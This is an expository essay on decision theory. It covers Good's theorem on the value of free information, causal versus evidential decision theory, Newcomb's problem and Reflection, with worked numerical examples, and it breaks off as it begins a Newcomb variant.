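# The value of free information in causal and evidential decision theory

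## The question and the concepts it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that bears on the result. The value of information is how much better she can expect to do if she learns something before she chooses. In 1967 I. J. Good published a short proof that a rational agent never expects to do worse by taking free evidence before choosing. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, call it a compelling position that nobody should pay to avoid such evidence.

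Yet under both main theories of rational choice, evidential decision theory and causal decision theory, an agent should sometimes decline free information. Schwarz describes cases for both theories in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow accept Good's proof as valid and conclude that the problem must lie in his premises. Much of the problem arises because an agent's own decision can be evidence about the world.

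Ahmed and Salow count information as free only if getting it takes no money or time and forgoes no other opportunities, so the advice does not oblige anyone to consult every available accountant about a tax return. Getting the information also must not change the facts on which success depends or the payoffs of later acts, so a test that uses up the thing being tested does not qualify. The information may change the agent's beliefs about those facts, since that is the reason for looking.

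### Acts, states and credences

A decision problem consists of the acts an agent can choose and the states of the world she is unsure about. An act and a state together determine an outcome, which has some value to her. Her credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, measured from 0 to 1, and her credences obey the rules of probability. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its outcomes across the states, with each state weighted by her credence in it.

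Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with a bet on a racehorse, Red Rum. The agent can either stake $1, for a profit of $1 if he wins, or not bet. Suppose her credence in a win is 0.4 (an invented figure). Betting then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 dollars, and not betting has 0, so she should not bet.

Now add a tipster, who will forecast either a win or a loss. His two possible forecasts form a partition, which is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. The agent trusts him somewhat, and her credences in the four combinations are these:

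| | Red Rum wins | Red Rum loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipster forecasts a win | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Tipster forecasts a loss | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Conditionalization is the standard rule for learning. When an agent learns a proposition E, she replaces each of her credences with her earlier credence conditional on E. If she hears a forecast of a win, her credence in a win rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and the bet is worth 0.5 dollars to her, so she bets. If she hears a forecast of a loss, her credence in a win falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, and the bet is worth about −0.67 dollars, so she keeps her dollar.

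### Two ways to weigh the states

Betting on Red Rum gives the agent no evidence about the horse and has no effect on him. Many other acts do influence the things that matter, so the states must be chosen carefully when evaluating them. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she would have had more fun without studying, so she should not study. Her reasoning ignores the fact that studying makes her more likely to pass. There are two ways to correct this mistake.

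An evidential decision theorist weights the value of each outcome by its probability given the act. The chapter gives the student a credence of 0.9 in passing if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Studying and passing has a value of 1, studying and failing −8, passing without study 5, and failing without study −2. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 if she studies and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 if she does not, so she should study.

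A causal decision theorist instead divides the possibilities into causal states. A causal state, written K, is a full description of everything relevant that the agent's acts cannot influence, including how outcomes depend on those acts. It can include "she would pass if she studied and fail if she did not", but not "she passes". Suppose the student gives credence 0.2 to a state in which she would pass either way, 0.7 to one in which she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 to one in which she would fail either way (an illustrative division that fits the chapter's figures). Studying is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, the same values as before.

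With causal states in hand, the difference between the theories comes down to one term. Write c for the agent's credences, V(A & K) for the value of doing act A in causal state K, and Σ for a sum over all the causal states:

V(A) = Σ c(K given A) × V(A & K)

U(A) = Σ c(K) × V(A & K)

Evidential decision theory says to choose an act with the highest evidential value, V(A), while causal decision theory says to choose one with the highest causal value, U(A). If chance affects the result even within a causal state, V(A & K) is itself an average over the possible results. Skyrms writes out that inner average in full in *The Value of Knowledge*, while other causal theorists start from the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to do A, this would happen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, these versions of causal decision theory make equivalent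 recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

V(A) measures how welcome the news would be that one is going to do A. U(A) measures how good a result one expects A to bring about, with one's opinion about the causal state held fixed. For the student the two agree, because her decision to study gives her no evidence about which causal state she is in. When an act does provide such evidence, c(K given A) differs from c(K), and V and U can rank the acts in opposite orders.

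### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to decision theory in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast her choice. If he expected her to take only the opaque box, he put the million in it, and if he expected her to take both, he left it empty. The agent knows all this, believes the predictor to be 99 percent accurate whichever choice she makes, and cares only about money.

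| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two columns are causal states, since nothing the agent does now can alter what the predictor did earlier. For the evidential values, the weights are her credences conditional on each act:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

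Evidential decision theory recommends one box by a wide margin. For the causal values, let p be her unconditional credence that the million is there:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000 whatever p is, so causal decision theory recommends it. The theories disagree even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, since with these prizes V is higher for taking one box whenever his accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent. Skyrms's version of the problem requires only that the probabilities of a correct prediction be above 0.6.

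Philosophers have disagreed about the right answer for more than fifty years. Those who favour one box argue that people who took one box nearly always went home with a million, while people who took both nearly always went home with a thousand, and that the agent is free to join either group. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the causal theorist's reply through an analogy with air travel. People who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Similarly, one-boxers had a million in front of them before they chose, and each would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The chapter adds a friend who helped to prepare the boxes and so knows what the opaque one contains. She would advise taking both whether it is empty or full, so it seems that the agent can follow her advice without receiving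 it. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, accuses the evidential theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news". A defender of one box can answer that the news is very good and that the agent's only aim is to end up with the money.

Taking one box is a symptomatic act, meaning that it is evidence for a state it does not cause. Symptomatic acts can also occur without a predictor. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a medical example based on a story that tobacco companies once promoted, in which smoking does not cause cancer and a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose someone who believes this story gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. Then V(smoking) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, while V(not smoking) = 0.2 × (−10) = −2. According to evidential decision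 theory, she should give up smoking, although she is sure that it does her no harm. The causal value of smoking is 1 higher than that of not smoking, whatever her credence that she will get cancer.

### Looking first, then choosing

Questions about free information involve two decisions. The agent first decides whether to look, which means taking the free information. She then chooses a terminal act, such as placing a bet or taking a box. Looking has no payoff of its own, so its worth depends entirely on what she does afterwards.

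One way to handle this is sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what she will choose later and uses that prediction to judge her present options. In the horse race, she predicts that she will bet after a forecast of a win and stay out after a forecast of a loss. Listening to the tipster is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2 dollars to her beforehand, against 0 for deciding at once. This calculation depends on what she expects her later self to do. Skyrms makes explicit that Good's proof assumes the agent is certain that she will conditionalize on what she learns and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Schwarz grants the same assumption before he builds his counterexamples.

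In resolute choice, by contrast, the agent adopts a plan for all the stages at the outset and keeps to it, even if she would later rather do something else. Suppose a dieter's shortest way home leads past a bakery. A sophisticated dieter who knows that she would go in takes the longer road, while a resolute one takes the short road, planning to buy nothing, and keeps to that plan. The tipster case involves no such conflict, because "bet only if he forecasts a win" is both the best plan in advance and what the agent will want to do once she has heard him. The two approaches lead to different choices when she can foresee that she will not want to carry out the plan that now looks best. It is unsettled which of them a rational agent should follow, and Bradley and Steele warn that the general approach to sequential decisions is a potential source of controversy in any argument about free evidence.

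A terminal act can be symptomatic, as taking one box is, and so can the act of looking. An agent's willingness to look may be evidence about the causal state, apart from anything she then sees. In *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) states this formally: c(K given that she looks) differs from c(K), although looking has no influence on K. Her credences can then change once because she has decided to look, and again because of what she finds. Good proved his theorem within Leonard Savage's classical decision theory, which, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz observes, does not allow the decision itself to provide evidence about the state, because it tacitly treats acts and states as probabilistically independent.

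## A free test before drilling for oil: Good's theorem

Suppose a landowner must decide whether to drill for oil. Her credence that there is oil under her land is 0.3. Drilling is worth 100 to her if there is oil and −60 if the well is dry, and not drilling is worth 0. The expected utility of drilling is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−60) = −12, so on her present information she should not drill.

A geologist then offers her a free test that will be positive with probability 0.8 if there is oil and negative with probability 0.8 if there is none. Her credence that there is oil and the test will be positive is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and her credence that the well is dry and the test will be positive is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. For a negative result, the corresponding figures are 0.06 and 0.56. The table shows how much each result contributes to each act's expected utility.

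| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 0.24 × 100 − 0.14 × 60 = 15.6 | 0.06 × 100 − 0.56 × 60 = −27.6 | −12 |
| Do not drill | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she decides without the test, she has to choose a whole row, and the better row is worth 0. If she waits for the result, she can choose the better cell in each column. She will drill after a positive result and not after a negative one. Beforehand, this plan is worth 15.6 + 0 = 15.6, so the test is worth 15.6. A test that was never wrong would be worth 0.3 × 100 = 30.

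### The proof

Good's theorem generalizes this comparison to any number of acts, states and results. Call each possible result a lesson, E. As before, c stands for the agent's credences and V(A & K) for the value of act A in state K. The small letters below show whether a sum or a maximum runs over acts, states or lessons. If the agent chooses now, she picks the act with the highest expected utility:

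Now = maxₐ Σₖ c(K) × V(A & K)

Exactly one lesson is true, so her credence in a state is the sum of her credences in that state together with each lesson. Substituting this sum for c(K) gives:

Now = maxₐ Σₑ Σₖ c(K & E) × V(A & K)

Write g(A, E) for the inner sum, Σₖ c(K & E) × V(A & K). This is the part of A's expected utility that comes from the possibilities in which E is true, and it corresponds to one cell of the table. So:

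Now = maxₐ Σₑ g(A, E)

If she looks first and learns E, her credence in each state becomes c(K given E), and she picks the act that is best by those new credences. Beforehand she does not know which lesson she will get, so she weights each one by its probability:

Look = Σₑ c(E) × maxₐ Σₖ c(K given E) × V(A & K)

The factor c(E) is the same for every act, so it can move inside the maximum. There it combines with c(K given E) to make c(K & E), which leaves:

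Look = Σₑ maxₐ g(A, E)

Now let B be the act she would choose without looking. B is still available after every lesson E, so maxₐ g(A, E) is at least g(B, E). Summing over the lessons shows that Look is at least Σₑ g(B, E), which is the value of choosing now. So the value of looking first, an average of maxima, is never less than the value of choosing now, the maximum of an average.

Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximize total net income. It can apply one tax regime to the whole country, or it can give each state the regime that works best there. In each state, the tailored scheme does at least as well as any uniform one, so it does at least as well overall.

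The two values are equal exactly when one act is among the best after every lesson that has positive probability. Otherwise looking is strictly better. If the oil test were only 55 percent accurate, drilling would be the worse act even after a positive result, so the test would be worth nothing. At an accuracy of 7/12, or about 58 percent, drilling and not drilling would tie after a positive result. The test could then change what she does, because she could break the tie by drilling. It would still be worth nothing, because not drilling would be among the best acts whatever the result.

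### The same result as a curve

The theorem also follows from the shape of a graph. Let p be the landowner's credence in oil. Drilling has an expected utility of 100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60, which is a straight line in p, and not drilling is a flat line at 0. The expected utility of her best act is the higher of the two lines, so it stays at 0 until p reaches 0.375 and then rises.

A graph made in this way from the highest of several straight lines is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. The test will move her credence from 0.3 either up to 0.24 / 0.38, about 0.63, or down to 0.06 / 0.62, about 0.10. Her best act is worth about 41.05 at the higher credence and 0 at the lower one. At her present credence, the line joining those two points has a height of 0.38 × 41.05 + 0.62 × 0 = 15.6, while the graph has a height of 0. The difference between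 these heights is the value of the test.

Frank Ramsey made this argument in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990). His agent adjusts continuous variables, like an investor who can put any sum into a well, rather than choosing from a short list of acts. Ramsey proves that under his conditions the graph of her best expected utility curves upward everywhere. He then asks what she gains by finding out whether some proposition K is true, when K matters to her only as evidence about something else. The gain is again the gap between a line and the graph, and it is positive unless K is irrelevant. The landowner's graph has straight stretches, so a weak but relevant test can be worth nothing to her. Ramsey's agent gains from even a weak relevant test, because she adjusts her choice after any shift in credence.

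### From Ayer's question to Good's note

Good wrote his proof in reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Ayer was criticizing the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. On this view, a horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride him and another given everything known about the race, and both probabilities are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to bet using the probability based on more evidence.

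By 1967 several people had published parts of an answer. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), has a section on the value of observation and an appendix on convex functions, and Skyrms credits him with proving a form of the theorem. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book on statistical decisions covers the value of sample information, where the question is whether to draw a sample before acting. Dennis Lindley stated part of the argument in a 1965 textbook. Good cited the 1961 and 1965 books and made no great claim to originality.

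Good's own contribution was a short general proof and its application to Ayer's question. Rudolf Carnap's "principle of total evidence" is that people should use all the evidence they have when they work out a probability. Good derived support for it from the rule of maximizing expected utility, a connection that he said "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science" had missed. The theorem is about gathering new evidence, while Carnap's principle is about evidence already in hand. Good argued that a person's existing evidence is a kind of record and that consulting it is itself an observation, so the theorem applies if consulting it takes almost no effort.

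### Expecting to do better and doing better

The theorem is about what the agent expects before she looks, so looking can still turn out badly. The landowner has a credence of 0.14 that the test will give a false positive, in which case she will drill a dry well and lose 60, whereas without the test she would have lost nothing. Her credence is 0.24 that the test will lead her to oil she would otherwise have missed, and 0.62 that it will be negative and she will not drill, just as she would not have without the test.

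The average also uses her own credences, and someone else may have good reason to expect her to lose by looking. Suppose the geologist's assistant agrees with her that the probability of oil is 0.3 but knows that the instrument is broken and reads positive half the time, whether or not there is oil. By his credences, letting her look is worth 0.15 × 100 − 0.35 × 60 = −6, so he should hope that she declines. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that she cannot expect to lose by looking, given her own trust in the test.

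The Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson connected expected gains with actual ones in a 1931 paper, which Torsell presents as an overlooked forerunner of Good's. She compared two bettors over a long series of bets, one who has only a general description of each event and one who also has a more specific description. Torsell illustrates the idea with a bag of coins that land heads half the time on average, in which red coins land heads with probability 0.8 and blue ones with probability 0.3. These figures imply that 40 percent of the coins are red.

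Suppose the bettor stakes a dollar at even odds on each of 100 flips (these stakes are invented), and that the frequencies match the probabilities exactly. If she cannot see the colours, she may as well always bet on heads, and she breaks even. If she can see them, she bets on heads for the 40 red coins and wins 32 times, a net gain of $24. She bets on tails for the 60 blue coins and wins 42 times, gaining another $24. When frequencies match probabilities, the better-informed bettor never ends up with less. Hosiasson did not think they have to match, so she gave a second argument that compares the sums of expected gains and drops most of this assumption. Her setting is narrower than Good's, but the core mathematics is the same.

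### What the proof assumes

The proof uses the same values V(A & K) for choosing now and for choosing later, so free information must not change the states or payoffs. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is.

The proof also assumes that the possible lessons form a partition and that the true one is all the agent learns. Because the lessons form a partition, c(K) can be divided among them. If two lessons could both be true, the sum would count some possibilities twice, and if all of them could be false, it would leave some out.

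The formula for looking assumes that the agent will choose the best act after each result, so she must be certain that she will update and choose rationally. Skyrms describes two people who should not be certain of this. One is a prisoner who believes that his captor will insert a worm into his brain that makes him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. If the landowner foresaw either fault in herself, she would expect to drill after a negative result and hold off after a positive one. Looking would then be worth −27.6 to her, and she should refuse the test. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that there are good reasons to be uncertain about how one will update, and that this uncertainty can make it irrational to accept free and relevant information.

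### Reflection

Conditionalization needs a proposition that sums up what the agent has learnt, and often there isn't one. The landowner might study a seismic image for an hour and come away more confident of oil, without being able to say what she saw that changed her mind. She might only think the problem over. The theorem still holds in such cases if she meets a condition called Reflection, which Skyrms labels condition M. For any proposition q and any credence function f that she might come to have:

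c(q given that her future credence function is f) = f(q)

In other words, her current confidence that there is oil, given that she will end up 60 percent confident of it, is 60 percent. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, traces the original principle to Bas van Fraassen in 1984 and says it is about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general.

Suppose the landowner expects that an hour with the image will leave her credence in oil at either 0.6 or 0, with equal probability. Given Reflection, her present credence must be the average, 0.3. If she ends at 0.6, drilling will have an expected utility of 160 × 0.6 − 60 = 36. If she ends at 0, she will not drill. Studying the image is therefore worth 0.5 × 36 = 18 to her now, even though she has no list of what the image might show.

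The general argument has the same steps. Reflection makes her present credence the average of her possible future credences. The value of the best act is a convex function of credence, so by Jensen's inequality its average over the future credences is at least its value at the present one. Reflection also ensures that she now agrees with the value her future self will put on each choice, so this average is what deciding later is worth to her.

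The right average is not enough without that agreement. Suppose she thinks the image is deceptive, so that she will end at 0.6 only if there is no oil. To keep her present credence at 0.3, her credence in oil given that she ends at 0 must be 0.6. Her future credences still average 0.3, but she expects to drill only where the ground is dry. Studying the image is worth 0.5 × (−60) = −30, so she should not study it. Skyrms's example of a failure is Ulysses, who believes that the sirens' song will convince him that the rocks are safe. Even supposing that it will, he does not now think they are safe. He is right to make sure that he cannot hear the song, or at least that he cannot act on it.

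Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's proof to a case between full conditionalization and an unexplained change of mind. Suppose the landowner glimpses a rock sample in poor light, and her credence that it is sandstone rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Her credence in oil is 0.5 if the sample is sandstone and 0.1 if it is not. Richard Jeffrey's rule keeps those two conditional credences fixed and changes only their weights, so her credence in oil rises from 0.3 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, which is just high enough to justify drilling. As Skyrms presents the argument, the statements about what her new credence in sandstone will be form a partition. If Reflection holds, her credences change as if she had conditionalized on one of those statements, so Good's proof applies. Skyrms then drops Jeffrey's rule and keeps only Reflection.

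In Good's original setting Reflection holds automatically, because the agent's future credence is her present credence conditional on the lesson. One can also argue from the value of information to Reflection. Suppose the landowner's present credence in oil, conditional on her credence ending at 0.6, is only 0.5. Someone offers her a bet that costs 0.55, pays 1 if there is oil, and is void unless her credence ends at 0.6. If it ends there, she will buy the bet, and by her present credences she will then lose 0.05 on average. So she already foresees that this change in her beliefs would lead her into a bad decision.

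In *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014), Simon Huttegger makes this idea part of a definition of learning, on which a genuine learning experience does not foreseeably lead to harmful decisions. From this he derives, for finite probability spaces, a reflection principle, which ties present credences to expected future ones. In his book *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning*, he says that reflection principles follow immediately from requiring that learning in general should never be expected to make decisions worse. *Superconditioning* (2024) shows that a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditionalization if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. Reflection is thus a good test of whether an agent regards a coming change in her beliefs as learning.

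### The independence of states and acts

The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory depends on an assumption Good adopted from Savage, that states are probabilistically independent of acts, including the act of looking. In the proof, the weights c(K) in the formula for choosing now are not conditional on the act, and the weights c(E) and c(K given E) in the formula for looking are not conditional on the landowner's looking. The assumption holds in her case, since neither drilling nor ordering a test is evidence about what lies under her land.

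When a terminal act is symptomatic, an evidential agent's weights, c(K given A), differ from one row of the table to the next, and the probability of a lesson can differ too. The proof compares the best act with B one lesson at a time, which works only if the lesson has the same weight under both acts.

Schwarz objects that the usual formula for the value of looking is a "hand-wavy shortcut" and not an application of Savage's theory, because it leaves out what the agent should believe on the supposition that she looks. For evidential decision theory, he works out two conditions that would justify the formula. First, each lesson must be as probable given that she looks as it is given that she does any particular act without looking. Second, given the lesson and the act, the probability of each outcome must not depend on whether she looked. The drilling problem meets both conditions.

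## A free gene test before treatment: Skyrms's version for causal decision theory

The landowner was uncertain only about what lay under her land, which determined what she would get if she drilled. In many decisions, the outcome still depends partly on chance even when the agent knows everything that she cannot influence. Suppose a patient must decide whether to take a drug. Some people have a gene that makes them sensitive to it, and her credence that she has the gene is 0.4. The table gives her chances of recovery (all the figures in this example are invented).

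| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Go without | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recovery is worth 100 to her and failing to recover is worth 0. Taking the drug has a causal value of 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 = 48, and going without it has a causal value of 50, so on her present information she should go without it. If she could first take a free, perfectly accurate gene test, she would take the drug only if she had the gene. That plan is worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66, so the test is worth 16.

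Even after a positive test, the drug has a one in ten chance of failing. In his proof, Good assigned a single payoff to each combination of act and state, but here each combination leads to a lottery. Skyrms asked whether the theorem still holds for causal decision theory when the act and state leave the outcome uncertain.

### If there is a fact about what would happen

One version of causal decision theory does not allow such lotteries. Robert Stalnaker suggested it in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper later developed it. To find the value of an act, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by her credence that it would follow if she did the act, and adds the results. The theory assumes that exactly one outcome would follow from each act. Either the patient would recover if she took the drug or she would not, and the same is true if she did not take it. That leaves four possibilities,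 and the table shows one way she might divide her credences among them.

| | Before the test | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover either way | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Would recover only with the drug | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Would recover only without it | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Would not recover either way | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The sum of the first two rows is her credence that she would recover with the drug. It is 0.48 before the test, 0.9 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one. Her credence that she would recover without the drug is 0.5 throughout, so the test is again worth 16.

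Skyrms observes that these four possibilities can serve as Savage's states. In Savage's theory, each state fixes what would happen if the agent did each act, and a list of what would happen under each act is enough to build a state. He grants that this is not quite a full translation between the two theories, but it is enough to extend Good's theorem to causal decision theory. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, similarly describes Lewis's causal decision theory as Savage's theory with a particular suggestion about which states to use.

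### If only the chances are fixed

In an indeterministic world, there may be no fact about whether the patient would recover with the drug, only a chance that she would. Lewis therefore used conditionals about chances, such as "if she took the drug, her chance of recovery would be 0.9". Each of Skyrms's causal states likewise fixes the chance of every outcome given every act. The two proposals are similar enough that a proof for one also applies to the other.

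On Skyrms's version, the value of an act in a causal state is an average over the possible outcomes, O:

V(A & K) = Σₒ c(O given A & K) × V(O & A & K)

For the drug and a patient with the gene, this is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Good's proof can use these averages in place of fixed payoffs, provided that learning the test result does not change them. Skyrms gives two conditions that together ensure this. For every outcome O, act A, causal state K and lesson E:

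(I) V(O & A & K & E) = V(O & A & K)

(II) c(O given A & K & E) = c(O given A & K)

Under condition (I), the test result doesn't affect how much an outcome is worth. Skyrms offers this condition as one precise way of saying that the information is free. Suppose any test result would go on the patient's medical record and raise her insurance premiums, so that a recovery would be worth only 70 to her. Taking the test would then be worth 0.4 × 63 + 0.6 × 35 = 46.2, and she should refuse it. This is consistent with the theorem, because the higher premiums mean that the test is no longer free.

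Condition (II) requires that, given the act and the causal state, the result does not affect the chance of any outcome. The gene test satisfies this condition. If the patient has the gene and takes the drug, her chance of recovery is 0.9 whatever the test result, so the result matters to her only as evidence about the gene.

### Why the second condition usually holds

Skyrms thinks condition (II) will hold whenever the agent has specified the causal states properly. If a test result changes her credence in recovery, given the drug and the state, she seems to have left something out of the state.

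Suppose the patient ignored the gene and used a single causal state, in which the drug gives her a 0.48 chance of recovery. A positive test would raise her credence in recovery with the drug to 0.9, which violates condition (II). She can satisfy the condition by splitting the state according to whether she has the gene, which she cannot influence. But she would still value the test correctly with the single state, because the drug would be worth 90 after a positive result and 20 after a negative one, as before. Condition (II) is therefore sufficient for the theorem but not necessary.

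Arntzenius gives the reasoning behind the condition in more detail. He takes causal states to be features of the world up to the moment of action. He supposes that the state and the act together fix the chance of each outcome, so that no other fact about the world before that moment would alter it. He then appeals to Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires an agent's credence in an outcome to match what she takes its chance to be. If the chance of recovery is 0.9 with or without E, her credence in recovery must also be 0.9 either way.

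It follows that the value the patient expects an act to have after she gets evidence about the past equals its value now. The drug is worth 48 to her now. After the perfect test it will be worth 90 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.6, which averages 48. Going without the drug is worth 50 before the test and after either result.

Arntzenius calls this agreement between present and expected future values Weak Desire Reflection. To argue for it, he imagines a friend who starts with the same beliefs and values as the agent and then learns something more. The friend can't pass on what they learned but can advise her how to act. Arntzenius argues that she should follow that advice, and so she should also trust her future self if the only difference is that her future self knows more.

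The result also holds for James Joyce's version of causal decision theory, which uses a kind of supposition called imaging. To suppose that she takes the drug, the patient moves her credence in each possibility where she doesn't take it to the most similar possibilities where she does. Arntzenius shows that present and expected future values are still equal if new evidence does not change the rule for moving credence. This requirement plays the same role as condition (II).

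### A report of the outcome itself

Some evidence violates condition (II) however carefully the agent describes the causal state. Suppose the patient can open an infallible report of whether she will recover before choosing whether to take the drug. If she lacks the gene and takes the drug, her chance of recovery is 0.2. But her credence in recovery given that act, that state and a report that she will recover must be 1.

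Splitting the states more finely helped with the gene, but it does not help here. Writing "she recovers" into the state would restore condition (II), but her choice influences whether she recovers, so her recovery cannot be part of a causal state. The student who reasoned that she need not study made the same mistake of putting something her choice influences into the state.

Arntzenius claims his result only for information about the world before the act. The report exists before the patient chooses, but its content depends on what happens afterwards. Lewis's version of the Principal Principle makes an exception for such "inadmissible" evidence. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow quotes Lewis's view that decisions of this kind are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", but argues that they raise no new problem for causal decision theory.

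### When asking for the test is a symptom

The argument also has a gap that doesn't depend on reports from the future. Free information must not change the states, which rules out a test that alters the patient's genes but not one that people with the gene are more likely to request. Yet the proof uses the same credences in the causal states whether or not the agent looks, as if looking could never be evidence about those states.

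Suppose the gene also makes people anxious about their health, so the patient's credence that she has the gene will rise from 0.4 to 0.6 if she asks for a test. Suppose too that the only available test is 60 percent accurate, whether or not she has the gene.

Good's formula for the value of looking starts from a probability of 0.4. A positive result would raise it to 0.5, where the drug is worth 55, so she would take it. A negative result would lower it to about 0.31, where the drug is worth about 41.5, so she would decline it. The formula gives this plan a value of 0.24 × 90 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.52 × 50 = 52.4, more than the 50 she gets by choosing now.

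But she will not follow that plan. By the time she sees the result, she will know that she asked for the test, so she will start from 0.6. A negative result will lower this only to 0.5, and she will still take the drug. A positive result will make her even keener to take it. She will therefore take the drug whatever the result, although asking for the test can itself change what she does.

Asking does not cause her to have the gene, so under causal decision theory she should weigh the states by her present credence of 0.4 when she considers whether to ask. With that credence, taking the drug regardless of the result is worth 48 and choosing now is worth 50, so she should decline the free test. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, showed that under the theory it can be rational to decline cost-free observations when a symptomatic act might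 influence later choices.

The proof fails at the step where the agent picks the best act after each lesson. She will pick the act that is best by the credences she will have after looking, but she now judges that choice by different credences. With the perfect test this difference would not matter, because the result would settle whether she has the gene whatever her initial credence, and looking would still be worth 66. When looking is symptomatic, it is no longer guaranteed to be worthwhile, though it may still be.

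Dziurosz-Serafinowicz makes the effect of the symptom explicit by deriving the value of looking from the causal formula, without taking Good's expression for granted. He assumes Reflection, and he assumes that the agent will be certain afterwards that she looked. In the notation used here, with Bₑ for the act that she will choose after lesson E, his result is:

U(look) = Σₑ c(E given look) × Σₖ [c(K) / c(K given look)] × c(K given look & E) × V(Bₑ & K)

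The fraction in square brackets removes the evidence that the agent gets from her own decision to look. For the patient, it is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 if she has the gene and 0.6/0.4 = 3/2 if she lacks it. With these fractions, the formula gives 48, the correct value. If looking is not a symptom, the fraction is 1 in every state and the formula reduces to Good's.

### The theorem that survives

The theorem for causal decision theory therefore needs a further condition. Suppose the information is free and bears on the outcomes only through the causal state. If looking is neither a cause nor a symptom of that state, then looking first never has a lower causal value than choosing now. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz credits this result to Skyrms and Arntzenius. Skyrms assumes the condition about symptoms without stating it, and concludes without qualification that Good's theorem holds for the most general form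 of causal decision theory.

Schwarz calls Skyrms's argument "hand-wavy" and suspects it is fallacious. His complaint is the same one he makes about Good's formula, and he tries to supply the missing derivation.

For causal decision theory, he finds that two conditions are needed. First, her choices must not causally influence which lesson is true. The second is a technical condition that he calls hard to understand and paraphrases roughly: she must be as likely to get a given amount of value by choosing an act after finding out the lesson as by choosing it without finding out.

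Schwarz's derivation also assumes that the agent learns only the lesson, and this is the assumption that fails for the anxious patient. Her asking influences neither her genes nor the accuracy of the test. But she learns that she asked as well as what the result is, and learning that she asked raises her credence from 0.4 to 0.6.

A further assumption is that choosing without looking is worth as much as the best terminal act. Schwarz shows that this can fail for a causal agent whose terminal acts are symptomatic. If she does not yet know which act she will choose, she may still expect whichever act she chooses to suit the state. Choosing without looking can then be worth more to her than any particular act. This problem does not arise in the patient's case, because she can predict that she will not take the drug if she is not tested.

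Schwarz is right that Skyrms's argument is incomplete and its conclusion too general. But the charge of fallacy does not hold once we add the assumptions that looking is not a symptom and that the agent can foresee what she would choose without looking. Under these assumptions, Good's two expressions are the correct causal values of her two options, and Skyrms's conditions are enough to complete the proof.

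## A look inside Newcomb's opaque box: why evidential agents decline

The anxious patient declined her test because asking for it was a symptom of the gene. A symptomatic terminal act can be enough to make an evidential agent decline free information, as Skyrms shows with a variation on Newcomb's problem. Before the agent chooses, the experimenter offers to let her look inside the opaque box, and warns her that the predictions are still accurate for people who get this offer.

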